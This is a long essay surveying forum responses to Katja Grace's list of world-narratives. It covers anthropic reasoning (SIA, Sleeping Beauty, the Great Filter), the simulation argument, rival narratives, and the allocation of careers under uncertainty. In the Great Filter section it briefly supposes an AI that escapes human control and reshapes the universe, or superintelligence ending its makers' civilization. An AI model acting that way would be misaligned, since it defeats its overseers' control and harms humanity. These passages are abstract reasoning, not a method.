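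The doubt seems better aimed at the older doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence that humanity will end fairly soon, since an early place would be surprising if trillions of people were still to come. SIA blocks that argument. Xu gives the example of a coin toss that creates either ten people or 1,000, in numbered rooms. SIA first favors the larger group by 100 to one. Finding oneself in one of the first ten rooms then favors the smaller group by the same factor, which brings the odds back to even. Grace's argument needs only the observation that one's civilization is technological and has not yet colonized space. Many civilizations could make that observation, so the commenter's own rule might allow it.

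The LessWrong user cubefox answered the doubt with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erase her memory of that awakening and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so the coin landed heads in about a third of awakenings. SIA also gives heads a probability of one third. According to cubefox, rejecting SIA-style reasoning could mean rejecting that answer.

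The rejoinder is fair but not decisive. People who answer one half can reply that the coin lands heads in half of the runs, and that Beauty knew before she slept that she would wake however it landed. The two camps disagree about whether to count runs or awakenings, which is close to the original question of whether to count worlds or observers, and the exchange ended without settling it.

SIA has serious problems of its own. If physicists are split between two theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA makes that theory a trillion times as likely as the other, without any need for the experiment that would decide between them. In another discussion, cubefox went further and argued that SIA makes it certain that the universe holds infinitely many observers, if this was possible to begin with. cubefox also objected that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had calculated the chance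 of an empty galaxy without accounting for our own existence in it, and so had greatly underestimated the number of civilizations.

Other readers changed their minds about Grace's argument, in both directions. *SIA won't doom you* is by a reader who at first found no flaw in her argument, then objected that every argument about the filter depends on time, while people know roughly how old the galaxy is. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* began as an objection and now opens with a note withdrawing it. Anyone who acts on the filter entry is therefore relying mostly on SIA and only slightly on astronomy.

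### Why the filter would not be AI

Grace also explained in earlier writing why she thinks the filter is unlikely to be AI. *SIA says AI is no big threat* considers an AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals. Such an AI would be as visible as any other colonist. If it emerged from Earth, our star would have passed the entire filter, even if humanity were dead. No such AI has reached our part of the universe, so civilizations that could build one must be extremely rare. If ours is one of them, the whole filter lies behind us. SIA counts heavily against this, because it favors worlds in which many civilizations reach our stage.

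Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if they were a random member of some chosen group of observers, so the result depends on the group. Grace concluded that we should strongly expect no such explosion if the group includes AIs, and strongly expect one if it doesn't.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI) points out that the inference can also be made in reverse. Someone confident that an expanding AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter is behind us. Evidence about AI can therefore bear on the filter, although someone who fully accepts SIA would need a great deal of it.

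A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the "very likely" in Grace's entry was too strong. They argued that the answer depends on the choice of probability distribution, and perhaps on our position near the edge of the galaxy, where survival may be easier and distant activity harder to see. They accepted "unlikely to be AI" only in the sense that the favorite in a large tournament is unlikely to win. The best candidate they could think of was some surprising technology.

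This treats AI as one candidate among many and doesn't answer Grace's point about visibility, though her point covers only AI that spreads. We wouldn't see a system that killed its makers and then broke down or stayed at home. The astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested that artificial superintelligence may be what ends technological civilizations, according to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024). That would explain the silence only if the superintelligence almost never went on to colonize space itself.

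### Whether we live in a simulation

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument leads to a choice of three conclusions, at least one of which must be true. Almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of the survivors run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. Let *f* be the share of civilizations that survive long enough, and *n* the average number of such simulations that each survivor runs. If each simulation has as many people as the real history, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

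*fn*/(*fn* + 1).

If 1% survive and run 1,000 simulations each on average, *fn* is 10 and the share is about 91%. Grace's entry asserts only the third conclusion, so anyone who believes it also needs a reason to doubt the first two.

SIA supplies one, and Xu, writing from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, used it against Grace's filter argument. A civilization that colonized galaxies could simulate vastly more people in our apparent situation than unsimulated planets could hold. If it simulated a trillion times as many, SIA would favor the simulation hypothesis over the late filter by a trillion to one. Xu did not endorse SIA, but he argued that anyone who uses it to support a filter ahead should instead conclude that we are simulated and hold no strong view about filters outside the simulation.

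The commenter with the statistics PhD attacked the simulation claim by counting observers in another way, which depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. They divided possible simulations into three cases:

- A fully quantum simulation needs hardware at least as massive as the matter it simulates, and probably many times more so, which means that simulated matter must be far scarcer than real matter.
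- A simulation that is not fully quantum splits into far fewer branches than a real quantum world does, so nearly all observers are in the real one.
- If the simulators' own physics branches even faster than quantum mechanics, nearly all observers should be in the simulators' world, and we should expect to find ourselves there.

*Does quantum mechanics make simulations negligible?* makes the same case in a separate LessWrong post. One reader who mostly expects to be in a simulation called the commenter's version the clearest argument they had seen against the idea. But the reader wondered whether the universe might be large enough for many fully quantum simulations, each with only a rough approximation of everything outside it. They also suggested that an ordinary simulation might inherit the branching of the quantum world its computer is in. The commenter replied that exact duplicates count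 as extra observers only if they later diverge.

A more damaging reply was that branching adds no weight. Physicists weight each branch by its Born measure, which is the probability of seeing that outcome. When a world splits, the branches divide its measure between them. After a world splits in half 100 times, there are about 10³⁰ branches, each with about 1/10³⁰ of the original measure, so the total is unchanged. If observers count in proportion to this measure, branching gives a real quantum world no advantage over a simulation.

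The commenter called this a cogent counterargument. They agreed that branches existing at the same time can differ in weight, but saw no reason why the total weight must stay constant over time. Their case requires the total amount of observation to grow as worlds split. The defender of conserved measure must assume that the quantity physicists use to predict what one observer will see is also the right one for comparing populations of observers. The commenter considered that assumption arbitrary.

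Conserved measure is the stronger position, because a growing total has a strange consequence. If a person's weight doubled every second, half of her total weight would fall in the last second of her life, and she should always expect to be about to die. The defender also objected that exponential growth would make the total infinite and leave predictions undefined. The commenter answered that the universe has finitely many particles and perhaps finite time, so the total would be finite. The defender accepted that time is probably finite but asked whether a good theory shouldn't also work if time is infinite, and the exchange ended there.

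## Rival narratives and objections to the list

A commenter on LessWrong thought Grace had taken all her narratives from a tiny part of the possible range, and that her selection showed rather well what makes LessWrong a "memetic tribe". *The Memetic Tribes Of Culture War 2.0* (Limberg and Barnes, 2018) uses this term for a group that shares a cluster of memes (ideas that spread as people copy them) and tries, directly or indirectly, to impose its picture of reality and its morals on others. Its examples include Black Lives Matter, the Christian right and the followers of QAnon.

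Limberg and Barnes put LessWrong in a tribe they call the Rationalist Diaspora, whose great fear is unfriendly AI, and class it as an "observer tribe" that mostly watches the culture war from the sidelines. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Memetic Tribes and Culture War 2.0 (Article Discussion)*, one participant thought this might be right, because people like them had things other than politics to focus on. The tribe label therefore fits Grace's list only partly. Her choices do reflect her circle, since few other people worry about acausal trade or Boltzmann brains, but she asks readers what to add, which suggests she isn't trying to impose the list on them.

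Another LessWrong reader asked what tribes had to do with existential threats, saying that a rationalist community should simply find and solve those threats. The commenter replied that the post was about narratives, not threats. Grace's list seems to support the commenter's point, since it also covers bad government and wasted effort.

### Eleven narratives from elsewhere

The commenter offered eleven alternatives, nearly all with an explicit role, which few of Grace's entries have. In the one called "karma", terrible parents raise children who become terrible parents, and people abused by the powerful go on to abuse whatever power they get. The role is to end one's own part in the cycle.

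In another narrative, humanity has gained power through technology faster than it has gained the wisdom to handle it, so people should seek wisdom rather than more power. Grace's entries about a vulnerable world reflect much the same worry. But Bostrom's remedy is much tighter government, while the commenter wants people themselves to change.

In a third narrative, Western civilization must collapse to make way for a successor, as Rome did for the West. The role of those who accept this narrative is to start building that successor. Someone who accepted Grace's own entry on Western decline might instead try to reverse the decline.

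The commenter also suggested that the world may be about to enter conditions that nobody has experienced, which would make every existing model useless. A person who believed this would prepare to do as little damage as possible and would distrust every other entry on both lists. In a related narrative, no story is both simple enough for one person to understand and complex enough for the world's problems. A person's role is then to take part in "collective sensemaking", open discussion through which a group might understand what none of its members could alone.

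Most of these roles are open to anyone, unlike useful research on aligning AI, which few people can do. Any parent, for example, can try not to repeat the cruelty of their own parents. But it is hard to tell whether one is succeeding, since someone seeking wisdom has no obvious way to check whether they have found any. In the commenter's most passive narrative, people should live in line with their true selves and let history unfold, as a neuron fires without planning what the brain will do. This narrative has a worse problem, because it would excuse a perfectly sincere tyrant.

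### What other readers would add

Several readers thought the list was too gloomy. One on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that most people live in a golden age, much richer than their ancestors and with better information than anyone before them. The commenter's own consumption was perhaps a hundred times their grandparents' at the same age. They allowed that progress might be slowing but thought it was continuing. Part of Grace's case for Western decline is that economic growth has stopped accelerating, which is compatible with the commenter's view because an economy can keep growing without accelerating.

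Another reader pointed out that even the pandemic had undone only a few years of gains. Forecasters expected the share of people chronically undernourished to rise from 8.9% to about 9.9%, which was terrible but still a quarter lower than in 2000. A critic answered that much of the new consumption is for show or goes to things people regret, and that it harms others while many still starve. The golden-age commenter agreed that the distribution was morally bad, but thought that sharing resources more equally could improve matters at most 100-fold, while creating more could do far better.

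On LessWrong, a reader complained that the list largely left out positive narratives, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that the world keeps getting better. Grace's hopeful entry on AI is an exception, though it is heavily conditional. The omission matters more for describing the world than for choosing a role in it, because knowing that things are going well doesn't help anyone decide what to do next. But the golden-age commenter argued that people need reminders of what to cherish and protect.

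Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, gives a more useful answer in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* (2018). He distinguishes optimism, a general expectation that things will go well, from hope, which a person can have while seeing overwhelming problems. He draws on psychological research in which hopeful people believe they can reach their goals and can think of ways to do so. A positive narrative that gives people a role would therefore need a plan as well as good statistics.

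**Traditional life.** One LessWrong commenter argued that much of what people evolved for is becoming a rare luxury in the West, mainly because of liberalism. The examples included a small tribe in which everyone knows everyone, the expectation of a loving mate and healthy family, reverence for ancestors, and clear social roles. The commenter thought people could lose these permanently even if they solved every other problem on the list. The commenter cited conservatives as evidence that the loss makes people miserable, but American surveys have usually found conservatives happier than liberals.

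Grace's entry on suffering is about people, and two readers wanted to add animals. Farmers raise billions of animals in very poor conditions, and most wild animals die painfully, soon after birth. If an animal's suffering counts for even a small fraction of a human's, there are so many animals that this could be one of the largest entries on the list. Animals also complicate her entry on consciousness, which is about minds people are about to create, because vast numbers of probably conscious animals already exist.

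**Climate and resources.** A LessWrong commenter called climate change a "badness multiplier", though not quite an existential threat, because shortages of farmland and drinking water would make disease and conflict worse. A reader on the other forum described a common story in which overpopulation and overconsumption lead to civilizational collapse and probably extinction. The reader added that people often feel fatalistic about it, perhaps because they seldom hear about improvements such as less acid rain and more whales. Sandberg also wrote on his blog that he was disturbed by how many people think climate change threatens human survival within about a decade, a belief that he thinks misreads the science and breeds fatalism.

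Other readers thought Grace's first two entries were too centered on America. Several Asian economies are growing fast, and China is on course to be a major power, so what looks like decline to Americans may be a change in which countries lead. Global inequality is vast, and one reader feared it could end in "techno-feudalism". Another counted seven signs of American collapse in Grace's entry and thought at least five also applied to Britain and France, which suggests that she was partly describing what any country looks like in a pandemic. A LessWrong commenter proposed replacing the item about Trump's popularity with one about a worldwide rise of nationalism and populism that elites poorly understand.

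**Shared understanding.** Some LessWrong readers thought the main development was that people can no longer agree on what is happening. One suggested that faster communication spreads whichever ideas are stickiest, whether or not they are true. Limberg and Barnes describe a similar "reality crisis", in which the two sides of a dispute cannot agree on what the dispute is about. If they are right, this problem comes before many of the others, because a public that cannot agree whether a pandemic is dangerous will struggle to respond to one.

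A final proposal was to prepare later generations to act well. The most important decisions may be decades or even millennia away, so the best thing to do now might be to build a community with good values and sound judgment, or to save money for it. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, savings grow about 130-fold in a century. But the plan fails if later trustees pursue different goals, and it makes little sense to anyone who expects AI agents to take control within a few decades.

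### Anders Sandberg's list

Sandberg also wrote a list of his own, *What is going on in the world?*, which he said he had "hacked together after breakfast" after reading Grace's. It must therefore be later than 17 January 2021, and he probably wrote it during the pandemic, since he describes remote work as drawing people out of cities at least temporarily. It has 57 entries, more than twice as many as hers, under four headings that he does not explain:

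- **Earth** (7 entries) is about physical and biological history, from the first lumps of matter in the universe to a species that reshapes its planet.
- **Water** (26 entries) is mostly about society, and includes the global middle class, tech billionaires and the crisis of academia.
- **Air** (15 entries) is mostly about technology, information and science.
- **Fire** (9 entries) is about ideas, values and the course of history.

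Sandberg describes his entries as stories that direct attention to different domains, not as trends or predictions. He says some are calls to action and others are only prompts for reflection. Few people could act on the slow aging of the galaxies, for example. He is most clearly detached from the material when he discusses existential risk, which he treats as just one way of framing global problems, competing with an older approach based on rights.

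He isn't trying to be consistent, so he can include opposing entries. In one, science and technology stagnate because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and each further step needs exponentially more resources. In another, better research tools speed up research, which leads to an intelligence explosion.

A simple model can produce either result. Suppose each advance makes the next one twice as hard but also increases the world's capacity for research. If capacity grows by half each time, each advance takes a third longer than the one before, and progress keeps slowing. If capacity triples, each advance takes only two thirds as long. When the first takes three years, the endless series then takes 3 + 2 + 1.33 + … = 9 years, though in reality something would run out first. The two stories differ only in how much each advance adds to research capacity.

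The historical record offers support for both stagnation and the singularity. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth rates have risen a great deal. The report considers whether AI could push world economic growth above 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Stagnation may therefore describe the period before AI can replace researchers, and the singularity the period after.

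Sandberg's last two entries are harder to reconcile. According to "business as usual", every era has seemed crucial to the people living in it, and solved problems give way to new ones. According to "hinge of history", choices and accidents now may set the course of events for a very long time. Grace's main entry on AI depends on the second narrative being true. Someone who believes the first has good reason to discount any story in which the present decides everything.

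One entry under Air has already proved partly wrong. It describes a new AI winter, in which disappointed investors and governments cut funding because deep learning fails to deliver everything at once. AI then heavily affects jobs that depend on perception, and possibly fields such as design and engineering. No such winter has come, as deep learning kept improving and investment in it grew enormously. Sandberg was right about engineering, since AI-written code became routine at many companies, as Narayanan observed. He wasn't offering forecasts, but a reader who took the story seriously might have put off working on AI during the years when the field grew fastest.

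### Objections to grand narratives

One LessWrong commenter doubted that the universe has to follow any high-level narrative, and didn't see how thinking in such terms helps. Another replied that narratives are simplified models, which are always wrong in some way but can still help people decide what to work on by picking out what matters. As an example, the second commenter cited LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Twitter profile described the present as the era of inadequate AI alignment theory and called any other facts about it relatively unimportant. The same commenter suggested that a list of alternatives can also weaken the influence of bad narratives people already live by, such as the belief that outdoing the neighbors will make them happy.

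The reply is a good defense of having some narrative, since nobody can weigh every fact before choosing a job, but it doesn't show that any particular narrative is a good model. Engineers can check a model of a bridge against the bridge, but a story about the central plot of the era can be made to fit almost any event, so its believers may never find out if it is wrong.

A second critic called the entries bold, unsupported claims that appealed to a tribe's values, then asked whether this was too harsh. Someone answered that it was, because Grace was collecting narratives that various people use, not asserting them. That is a fair reading of the post, but anyone who chooses a career based on an entry still needs evidence for it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested adding links.

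One critic raised a subtler objection to Grace's closing question, whether some simple story makes sense of the reader's choices. The critic pointed out that it invites people to report the narratives they accept and not the ones they reject. Suppose 1,000 people read the list and 980 of them reject each entry. If only supporters comment, each entry will still seem to have 20 thoughtful people behind it. Posting on LessWrong makes this worse, because its readers are unusually likely to take such ideas seriously. The critic would have asked instead whether any narrative was the main conscious reason for a major decision.

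Many readers volunteered their disagreements, including the statistician who rejected the entries on the Great Filter and the simulation. The statistician strongly agreed that institutions could be far better, and was devoting much of their spare energy to democracy and voting. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum came close to giving the critic what they wanted. Existential risk resonated most with this reader, while acausal trade and quantum worlds seemed true and important but had little bearing on their choices. The entries about externalities and wasted effort also seemed true, but the reader wasn't sure they could do anything about either problem.

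Another LessWrong commenter thought almost all the entries could have appeared 50 years earlier, with Nixon in place of Trump and a famine in place of the pandemic. Yet people are better off now than they were then. Someone replied that the story of Western decline over half a century would have been much less popular in 1970, when people could see how much richer they were than in 1920. Several of the stranger entries are also too recent to have been on a list in 1970. Hanson's paper on the Great Filter, for example, dates from 1998.

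The objection is strongest against stories of steady decline, which half a century of improvement contradicts. It is much weaker against stories about rare disasters. If the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war were 1% a year, there would be a 61% chance of getting through 50 years without one, so its absence since the 1970s is not surprising. At 10% a year, the chance would be about 0.5%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the most alarming estimates, but it is compatible with a risk large enough to justify devoting a career to reducing it.

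### Spreading people across narratives

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people hold a wide range of the list's narratives at low confidence. For each one, at least some people would act as though it were true, ideally while remembering how uncertain it is. Newcomers would work where their skills and interests added most.

This approach removes entries about futility early. As another commenter argued, nihilism might be true, but it has no practical relevance for anyone who isn't certain of it, because if nothing matters, they lose nothing by choosing as though something does.

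For the other entries, imagine a graduate who could either research AI alignment or work on reforming public institutions. She gives a 30% chance to the narrative in which AI agents decide the future and 70% to the one in which better institutions matter most. The table shows how much good she would do in each job, in invented units.

| | If the AI narrative is right | If the institutions narrative is right | Expected value |
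|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 100 | 5 | 33.5 |
| Institutional reform | 10 | 40 | 31 |

She should narrowly prefer alignment research, even though she thinks the narrative behind it is probably wrong. The two jobs have equal expected value if she gives the AI narrative a 28% chance. If she would be twice as good at institutional reform as assumed in the table, its expected value rises to 62, well above that of alignment research. Her talents can therefore affect the choice more than a fairly large change in her worldview.

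Uncertainty alone is not a reason to spread people across fields. If 100 graduates faced this choice and each did the same amount of good regardless of how many others chose the same field, all 100 should go into alignment research. The reason to spread them is diminishing returns. Suppose the good done in each field grows with the square root of the number of people in it, so that four times as many people do twice as much good. The best split is then about 54 in alignment research and 46 in institutional reform. If 80 were working on alignment and 20 on institutions, the next graduate would do nearly twice as much good by choosing institutions.

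The method breaks down when one narrative's claimed stakes are vastly larger than the others'. Someone who thinks only AI matters in the long run might replace the 100 in the table with a million. Alignment research then ranks first even if the AI narrative has only a one in 28,000 chance of being right. Diminishing returns no longer keep people spread out, since the best split sends practically everyone into alignment. Grace's own entry describes this problem with expected utility. To keep people spread out, a community would have to limit how much any narrative's claimed stakes can count, or assign people according to how likely each narrative is, regardless of its stakes.

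Low confidence is also hard to maintain over a career. Limberg and Barnes argue that the ideas that spread best keep their believers agitated and make them interpret everything in the same terms. Someone who has spent ten years acting as though a story were true also has a strong incentive to believe it. And the community can spread people only across narratives that somebody has thought of. Animals and climate change were missing from the list until readers brought them up.
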